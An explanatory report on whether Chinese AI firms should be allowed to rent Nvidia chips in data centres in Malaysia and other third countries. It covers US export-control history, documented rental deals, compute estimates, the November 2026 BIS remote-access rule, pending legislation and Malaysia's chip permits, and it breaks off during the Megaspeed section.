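# Should Chinese AI firms be allowed to train models in third-country data centers such as Malaysia's?

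## How do Chinese firms train models abroad, and why was it legal?

In offshore training, a Chinese company trains an AI model on chips in a data center outside China. The chips are usually advanced Nvidia processors, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The data center usually belongs to an operator in a country such as Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan, and the operator rents the Chinese company time on the chips. This was legal for years because US export controls applied to the shipment of chips, and renting a chip does not involve shipping it to the renter. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts the practice.

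### What a training run needs, and what Washington controls

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, the developer starts from random values, runs text or images through the model, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. This takes so much arithmetic that developers spread it over hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks or months.

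A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model as six times the parameters in active use, times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue applied this rule to five Chinese models released in 2026, assuming the chips ran at 35% of their theoretical speed. His best estimates range from about 500 to 3,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per model, mostly for two to three months. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, whose developer disclosed using 2,048.

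A developer therefore needs the chips for a limited time and keeps the trained model as a file, so renting chips is a close substitute for owning them. Physical possession still matters for some uses, such as autonomous weapons, but rented computing power is more than enough to train a leading model, as Tan (2026) argues in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Exporters need a license from BIS to ship a controlled item to a restricted country, user or use. In October 2022 BIS stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and comparable chips to China by setting limits on arithmetic speed and on the bandwidth of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. BIS restricted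 those a year later. Nvidia then sold China the much slower H20 until April 2025, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. By May 2026 Nvidia could not sell Blackwell chips to Chinese customers. It needed approval to sell them the older H200, and could reportedly sell no more than 75,000 per customer, as King (2026) noted in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*.

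### Renting, buying and smuggling

Chinese developers have reached restricted chips in three ways, and before November 2026 each had a different legal status.

Chinese firms could legally rent chips from non-Chinese operators. US rules let operators in permitted countries buy the chips and resell access to them as a cloud service, as TechSpot explained in its account of Alibaba and ByteDance moving their training offshore. Renting was legal even when the data center was in the United States. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was renting Nvidia's best chips there from the American company Oracle, and that the state-owned carrier China Telecom had sought a similar deal.

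From November 2023, an exporter needed a license to sell the chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. BIS counts a buyer as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere. (The same test covers Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo.) But if a Malaysian operator owned the Nvidia servers, renting them to the same Chinese company did not create a license requirement.

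Smuggling chips into China was and is illegal. The usual method is diversion, in which a middleman buys chips legally for one country and moves them to another. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Some of them probably passed through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes as consistent with smuggling. Smuggled chips end up in China, beyond the reach of US inspectors and Nvidia's service staff, whereas the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, including in Malaysia, stay with operators that Washington can pressure.

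The rule on subsidiaries became confusing in 2025. That January, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in the process BIS moved the headquarters requirement for some items to a different section of its regulations. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS stated in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it had not. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), read the guidance as clearly keeping the license requirement, even for recipients in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia.

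Accounts differ on whether Chinese subsidiaries had bought chips without licenses in the meantime. An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" had circulated in Washington two days before the guidance. The following week, Trump administration officials argued among themselves over whether their policy had left a gap and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. This account comes from Bloomberg, as cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Tech Times presents the purchases as fact and describes an 18-month gap, though the dates it gives put the gap at about 12 months. BIS says it enforced the requirement throughout.

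Two details of the guidance suggest that BIS thought some unlicensed sales were possible, though neither amounts to an admission. The guidance pointed exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations, and it let genuine data center operators keep using chips already in place until further notice.

### Why renting was not an "export"

The regulations were designed around the movement of physical goods. They apply when someone ships a controlled item abroad, sends it on from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new party within a country. Shipping servers from Nvidia's partners to a Malaysian operator was an export, so BIS could ask who the buyer was. When a customer in Beijing later logged in and ran a program on those servers, this was not an export or a transfer, because the chips stayed in Malaysia with the same operator.

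BIS set out this reasoning in a series of advisory opinions, which are its answers to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. In January 2009 it considered grid and cloud computing, in which a provider sells the use of its machines over a network. It concluded that "the provider of the computational capacity would not be the 'exporter'" when a customer used the machines to produce data and then sent it abroad. The provider had sold a service, and the customer was the exporter of its own results. In 2011 BIS concluded from this that the provider did not need licenses for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data on its network.

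In a third opinion, in 2014, BIS found that a company did not export its software by letting customers run it in the cloud without downloading it. In *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins credits that opinion with letting online software businesses grow without having to treat each customer session as a possible export. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), lawyers at Wiley Rein read the opinion more broadly, as reaffirming the 2009 position on computing power. On either reading, a company exported a chip or program only if the customer received it.

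These opinions were a narrow legal basis for the chip rentals that followed. Latham & Watkins point out that each depended on its own facts, that they addressed providers' duties, not users', and that BIS never meant them as a full set of rules for the cloud. BIS also wrote them before AI training made rented computing power strategically important, and long before Chinese companies rented chips by the thousand.

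Renting abroad was also legal partly because BIS chose not to restrict it. BIS could have attached conditions to chip export licenses that barred foreign data centers from serving Chinese customers, but historically it did not use that power, as Tan observes. It had far less power over data centers inside the United States, because a sale from one American company to another is not an export. Still, in May 2025 the Trump administration warned American companies to take steps to keep customers from using US chips to train Chinese models.

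### Sixty hard drives to Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report by Huang and Lin (2025), gives the best-documented account of a single offshore training run, though Huang and Lin do not name the company.

In early March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia. Each had a suitcase with 15 hard drives, and the 60 drives together held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. Nvidia's standard AI server holds eight GPUs, so this was probably around 2,400 chips, or slightly more than DeepSeek disclosed for V3. (The retelling in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives each drive 80 terabytes and arrives at 4.8 petabytes. The original figure is for the whole load, and the suitcases carried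 data, not chips.)

The company flew the data in because sending it over the internet could have taken months. This is plausible, since 80 terabytes takes about 74 days to send at a steady 100 megabits a second. Engineers in China first spent more than eight weeks refining the data sets and adjusting the training program, because large changes would be hard once the data had left the country. In Malaysia the team loaded the data from the drives onto the servers and set out to build the model. They later flew back to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

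The company had used the same data center in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. Nvidia and its vendors then began to audit the end users of their chips more strictly. Late that year, the data center asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. To avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs, the engineers also split the drives among four suitcases instead of packing them all in one, as they had a year earlier.

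Nothing in the account clearly broke US law, despite the concealment, because the company rented the servers. Had the Kuala Lumpur entity bought them, the headquarters test would have applied, though an offshore parent would have made the Chinese owner harder to spot. Huang and Lin caution that outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone has violated a rule, because there are so many intermediaries between Nvidia and the final user. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, told them that Chinese remote access "was something we were consistently concerned about".

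### Larger tenants

Three hundred servers is a small order by the standards of the deals that followed.

| Chinese tenant | Owner of the chips | Place | Chips | Stage when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison | Jakarta, Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwell | in use, November 2025 |
| Tencent | Datasection | Osaka area, Japan | 15,000 Blackwell B200 | three-year contract, December 2025 |
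| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | about 36,000 Blackwell B200 | planned, March 2026 |

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal traced the chips it uses from Nvidia to Aivres, a California server maker, and then to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which paid around $100 million for 32 racks. The chips went to Jakarta and stayed there, although the headline of PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia...* has them making "their way to China". Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

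Indosat bought the racks only after it had secured its Shanghai customer. When an operator buys to order like this, the only difference between renting and owning is who is named as the buyer. The Chinese firm Inspur, which the US put on its trade blacklist in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company.

Tan plays down the INF Tech case, arguing that 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. But if the estimates from Unemployment Labs are even roughly right, a cluster of that size could train one of the better recent Chinese models in a few months, though American laboratories use far larger clusters.

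Tencent's contract is worth at least $1.2 billion. That works out to about $80,000 per chip over three years, or roughly $3 an hour. The Japanese company Datasection owns the chips, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, an article by the data center vendor Introl.

Aolani planned to install about 500 Blackwell systems of 72 chips each for ByteDance. The systems, again supplied by Aivres, could cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani told the Journal that it was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*, so most of the cluster had yet to be installed. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Nvidia considered the arrangement legal as long as the cluster complied with US export controls when built.

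ByteDance's older partner in the region is Oracle. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (2025), Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball credit that relationship with turning Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, into the world's second-largest AI hub. Alibaba has also trained its latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, but no reliable count of those chips has been published.

### How much computing power is involved?

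Nobody outside the cloud companies knows the total, and published estimates have wide ranges. They are measured in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.5.

ChinaTalk built its estimate from known projects. Its analyst assigned a range of possible sizes to each cluster that Chinese companies reportedly used in Southeast Asia, added ranges for data centers elsewhere based on tender documents and press reports, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered deals. A Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each range, then gave a median of about 1.03 million H100-equivalents and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The analyst described this figure as extremely uncertain.

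King instead estimated an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers sold from 2022 through 2025. She subtracted the chips that went to China or to companies that do not rent them out, then those taken by American AI laboratories. After further sorting, she arrived at about 9 million that Chinese firms could in principle rent. For the lower limit, she added up what journalists had reported, which came to 670,000. She thinks the true number is probably near the lower limit, if the reports are accurate. That limit is close to ChinaTalk's median, but both rely on the same press reports, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

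For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies held 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and offshore chips, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). By that estimate, renting would add between 58% and 88% to their stock.

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* entry, updated in October 2026, lists about 584,000 H100-equivalents at a single campus in Johor and gives the owner of the chips as unknown. Whoever owns them, these totals could change greatly depending on who rents them.

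ChinaTalk also doubted that Chinese firms could use the rented chips for large training runs, because of long-distance network delays. This is the weakest part of its analysis, since training depends on fast links between chips in the same building, and a short lag between Beijing and Johor hardly matters to the engineer who starts the job. One reader of the article suggested a more likely obstacle, China's own limits on sending user data abroad.

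### Blackwell traces in Chinese models

In November 2026, news spread that leading Chinese models carried the "fingerprint" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The news came from a study by Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher DePue.

The method relies on the random numbers that fill a model before training begins. Software generates them from a starting value, the seed, and the pattern also depends on how the chip divides the work among its cores. Traces of these numbers survive training, so DePue's team searched published model weights for them, testing roughly 6 trillion combinations of seed and core layout to find the best match. Six models released since April 2026, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, matched chips with 148 or 152 cores, which suggests Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, the previous generation.

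The statistical evidence is strong. Chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma (a measure of distance from random variation), but the best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. If a Blackwell chip created a model's starting values, it is reasonable to infer, though not certain, that Blackwell chips also did the training.

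The traces do not show which route a company used. A B200 in a rented data hall in Johor produces the same numbers as one smuggled into Shanghai. DePue states that his findings do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke the law. Nine months earlier, a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips, which could violate export controls, but declined to say how the government knew, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The study supports the official's statement that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips.

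A missing Blackwell trace also doesn't show that a company trained only in China. The newest Alibaba and Tencent models with readable traces both matched Hopper, even though Alibaba trains in Southeast Asia and Tencent has a contract for 15,000 Blackwell B200s in Japan. A Hopper match is ambiguous because the H800, which Nvidia legally sold to China for about a year, leaves the same pattern as the restricted H100 and H200.

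## What has Washington done to close the route?

The Biden administration tried to find out who was renting American computing power and then to ration the chips available abroad. The Trump administration dropped the rationing plan, issued warnings, and in November 2026 began requiring licenses for large rentals to Chinese companies.

### Customer checks and chip quotas under Biden

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and their foreign resellers would have had to do the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

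The proposal would have given Washington more information about Chinese tenants without stopping them from renting. It applied only to American providers and their resellers, so it did not cover a Malaysian company that bought Nvidia servers and rented them out under its own name. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized its purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying large chip clusters to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. Every other country, including Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, received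 a quota.

BIS set the quota in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is how many trillion operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could import chips totaling 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met BIS's security standards could obtain separate allowances, and an approved American cloud company could place up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one of these countries.

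This limit would have been tight for Malaysia. The 36,000 B200 chips that Aolani planned to install for ByteDance come to about 1.3 billion TPP, well above the quota for the whole country. An operator of that size would have needed its own allowance, approved by BIS.

The rule had no general ban on Chinese tenants, but it required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights. A Chinese company that trained such a model in Malaysia would have needed a license to take it home. But the requirement applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 by the usual rule of thumb. Published weights were exempt, and most leading Chinese developers publish theirs. The quotas would therefore have constrained Chinese tenants far more than the control on weights.

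### Reversal and warnings under Trump

Exporters were due to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance on chips used to train Chinese models. It warned that exporters might need a license if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would use their chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider that already had the chips might also need a license under the same conditions. Because the guidance was limited to those uses, it had little effect on ordinary commercial rentals. A company that rented servers to train a chatbot could truthfully say it had no military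 customer, and an exporter would rarely have evidence to the contrary.

Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licenses for AI chips shipped to Malaysia and Thailand. The rule was meant to keep chips from being diverted to China, and would have let American companies keep shipping without a license for a few months. The department did not issue it at the time. In November 2026 it imposed the same kind of requirement for shipments to those two countries and three others.

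Meanwhile, the administration relaxed the controls on selling chips to China itself. Under a rule in force since 15 January 2026, BIS reviews applications to export chips such as the Nvidia H200 to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it will deny them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200 (about 15,800) but not the B200 (about 36,000).

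The conditions appear in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. An exporter may send China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. The applicant must list any remote users located in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

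By early 2026, a Chinese company needed a US license to buy an H200 for a data center in Shanghai, but not to rent a much faster B200 in Johor.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. The rule took effect three days later. BIS used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment period, as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported. Unusually, BIS did not draft the rule itself. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with both ordering the rule and writing it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's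 official term for AI.)

The main provision is a control on end use, meaning what happens to a chip after delivery. The text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to export, reexport or transfer an advanced AI chip if the supplier has "knowledge" that it is going to a certain kind of data center. The control covers any data center, wherever located, that will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to a company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or to one whose ultimate parent is. (Johnson describes the control as applying to data centers inside embargoed countries, but what matters is where the customer has its headquarters.)

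In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Under the rule, BIS also expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including indirect Chinese ownership. A supplier therefore could not rely on just the name of a tenant like the Kuala Lumpur entity described by the Wall Street Journal, which had Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. A supplier that investigated properly and was still deceived would have a much better defense.

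"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. A foreign server maker also cannot avoid it by building the chips into its own product, because the rule sets no minimum share of US content.

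The control also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and two years later rents them to a Chinese AI company. If the rental exceeds the threshold, the operator then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export.

BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban offshore training. For the newest chips, the rule is more lenient on paper than the policy on sales, since BIS still presumes it will deny a license to ship a B200 to China. How restrictive the rule is in practice depends on decisions BIS has yet to make.

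The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption matters greatly to ByteDance, whose main products depend on recommendations. It will also be hard to police, because a company can switch the same chips from running a recommender system to training a language model.

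### Five countries and two deadlines

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. A license is required even if the data center has no Chinese customers. US controls already covered shipments to many other countries, including Vietnam and the Gulf states, but not to these five. That helps explain why operators could so easily build up large stocks of chips in Malaysia.

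Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the country requirement. In return, they must send monthly reports to BIS, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not cover the control on Chinese tenants. For example, Oracle can receive chips in Johor without a country license, but it still needs a license if those chips will provide ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP for anything other than recommendations.

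BIS also threatened import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the US export control system for governments that tolerate evasion. Foreign companies involved in evasion could end up on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

Another provision requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a license. The provision is meant to stop Chinese-headquartered firms from having advanced chips made through third countries, which is a separate issue from renting Nvidia chips.

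The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Data centers that were selling significant computing power to Chinese companies before its publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a license to continue.

### How large is 12 million TPP?

At 15,800 TPP each, about 760 H100s reach the threshold. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough. All the large rentals that journalists have reported would exceed it:

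| Rental | Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company, Malaysia, 2025 | 2,400, if H100s | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 B200 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

If the company that flew its data to Malaysia in suitcases was renting H100s, it would now have to rent fewer than 95 servers, instead of about 300, to avoid the rule.

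But the threshold limits the computing power a company uses at any one time, not the total it uses over time. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are about as fast as H100s. A company with 750 H100s could do the same work in roughly five months without a license. Unemployment Labs estimates that the smallest of the five Chinese models of 2026 needed about 500 Blackwell chips for two or three months. With 330 chips, the work would take three to five months. The largest model needed about 3,000 chips, so training it with 330 would take a year and a half or more, too long for a company trying to keep up with its rivals.

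Chinese developers could also rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites. That would give them computing power to run experiments, train smaller models and serve customers. It would not help much with one very large training run, because the sites would have to be networked and would then probably count as linked.

### Is the rule on firm legal ground?

The rule requires a license to move or transfer chips. It does not make remote access an export, and so it fits awkwardly with BIS's 2009 opinion that selling computing power over a network is not an export by the provider. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule considerably narrows this position but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

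This hardly matters for new shipments. A server going from Taiwan to Malaysia is subject to US export controls, and BIS has long restricted shipments according to their intended use. If an operator later rents chips already in Malaysia to a Chinese company, BIS can argue that the rental is an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay in the same racks. The regulations define such a transfer as a change in an item's end user or end use within a foreign country. The operator could answer that it remains the user and that its use, selling computing time, has not changed.

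BIS's position is weakest for rentals that began before 19 November 2026. If an operator lawfully imported its chips for a Chinese tenant and still serves that tenant, the chips have not moved and their use has not changed, so it is hard to say what the license would authorize. The stated penalty for operators that miss the 90-day deadline is that they will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS is relying more on its control over their next shipment than on its power over the chips they already have.

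BIS would have more power over those chips if the original export had been illegal, because US law forbids anyone to knowingly use an illegally exported item. Morrison Foerster calls several of the rule's assertions about the legal status of past deals "significant but contestable". Hogan Lovells noted, however, that the May 2026 guidance had let data centers keep using even unlicensed chips for the time being.

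Courts may not settle these questions soon. The 2018 act exempts export control rules from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal regulations, so an operator might have to break the rule and then contest the penalty. Few would take that risk, since a data center would struggle without access to new Nvidia chips and support. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that some operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their chips. The threat may therefore work even where its legal basis is doubtful.

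Data centers inside the United States are a larger gap. The license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't cover domestic sales, even though the phrase "wherever located" seems to include U.S. data centers. Nanos and colleagues write that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. On that reading, ByteDance could lose access to a cluster in Johor and legally rent the same chips in Texas. Washington could monitor that use more easily but would have less power to block it.

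### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would address these problems by adding remote access to the activities that the 2018 act lets BIS control. It defines remote access broadly, as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. BIS could then require a license for renting access to chips, even if no chip had moved. The bill would also cover chips in the United States, because controlled items there already fall under BIS's jurisdiction. BIS would still have to write the rules, so the bill would not ban anything by itself.

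The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate version is S. 3519.

One dispute concerns how the bill defines cloud services. The term can mean rented chips or any program people use online, including ordinary business software. BIS's 2014 opinion kept most such software outside export controls, but a broad definition would let a future administration restrict it. Congress could limit the bill to rented computing power, but then a provider might train a model on a Chinese customer's behalf and call the product software. A definition based on the amount of computing power supplied, like the threshold in the November rule, would avoid much of this problem.

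The Remote Access Security Act's best chance of passing soon is as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress normally approves in December. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to restrict advanced chip sales to China. Members of his committee, which oversees export controls, want them in the defense package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, does not name the bills, so it is unclear whether he endorsed the Remote Access Security Act. Another chip bill, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to report their location, which would help against smuggling but would not stop a Chinese company from legally renting chips in Johor.

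Nanos and colleagues still listed the Remote Access Security Act among legislation "on the way" on 4 December. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and the House will have to vote again.

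## What have Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbors done?

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to move advanced AI chips out of the country, but the requirement does not cover renting chips to Chinese companies. Singapore does not enforce US export controls, though it investigates companies suspected of lying about their chip purchases. Both governments moved closer to the US position in November 2026, when BIS issued its remote access rule and blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed.

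### Malaysia's stake in the industry

Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, 55 of which were operating in November 2026, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. That was 35.2% of all approved investment, compared with 0.4% for data centers in 2021.

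Malaysia depends on both sides of the dispute for investment. Across all industries, the United States was its largest foreign investor in those nine months, with about RM60 billion. China and Singapore followed with about RM38 billion each.

Chinese customers matter even more to the data centers already running. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The estimate is hard to check because Malaysia does not require data centers to disclose their end users. The estimated share is close to Nvidia's limit for its cloud partners, which can do at most 49% of their business with Chinese customers.

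### The July 2025 permit

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives to Malaysia to train a model on rented Nvidia servers. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) responded that it was checking whether anyone had broken local law. It added that Nvidia servers were not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, and that data centers could make their own commercial decisions within Malaysian law. Bernama's *MITI Probes Alleged Breach Involving Nvidia-powered AI Chips* also reports that Malaysia was neutral on unilateral sanctions but advised companies to follow any foreign export controls that applied to them, to avoid penalties abroad.

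A month later, on 14 July 2025, MITI announced that exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US AI chips would need a permit, effective immediately. The announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, a "catch-all" provision for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list but that an exporter knows or suspects will be misused.

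The exporter must email an assessment form to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the chips move, listing the chip model, the quantity, the end user, the final destination and any US authorization to re-export. The secretariat then decides whether the shipment needs a permit. According to MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, the requirement covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of an H100's, and some slower chips. It also covers servers containing such chips and shipments through free trade zones. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million, and an individual faces up to ten years in prison.

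The legal basis may be narrower than MITI's announcement suggests. The law firm Rahmat Lim, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), points out that section 12 concerns "restricted activity", which the act defines in terms of weapons of mass destruction. On a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect such a use need not notify anyone. But MITI's guideline tells everyone whose chips meet the technical specifications to submit the form. An exporter prosecuted for sending chips to an ordinary Chinese AI company could therefore argue that the law did not apply.

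Even on MITI's broader reading, the permit requirement does not affect renting, because it applies when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. If an operator imports servers, installs them in Johor and rents them to a company in Beijing, the chips stay in Malaysia and the operator needs no permit. The tenant can also take its finished model back to China, because the rule covers hardware and not model weights. Malaysia does not require a license to import AI chips either.

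The permit was meant to prevent smuggling. The day after the announcement, Tengku Zafrul, then the trade minister, told reporters that investigators had so far found no evidence of it, according to The Vibes' *MITI finds no evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025). This is weak reassurance, since nobody needed a permit to send the chips onward before July 2025. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade is also consistent with smuggling.

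### Megaspeed

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed International, a cloud company, in Singapore in 2023. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). In a letter to the Commerce Department, US Senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote that Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of American chips. Relying on a press report, he also called it a spin-off of 7Road, which he described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

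If Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China without a license, it broke US law. If it kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, it was doing what other operators did legally before November 2026. But if its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, as Cotton's account implies, exporters needed a license to sell it the chips.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the US investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials jointly inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation.

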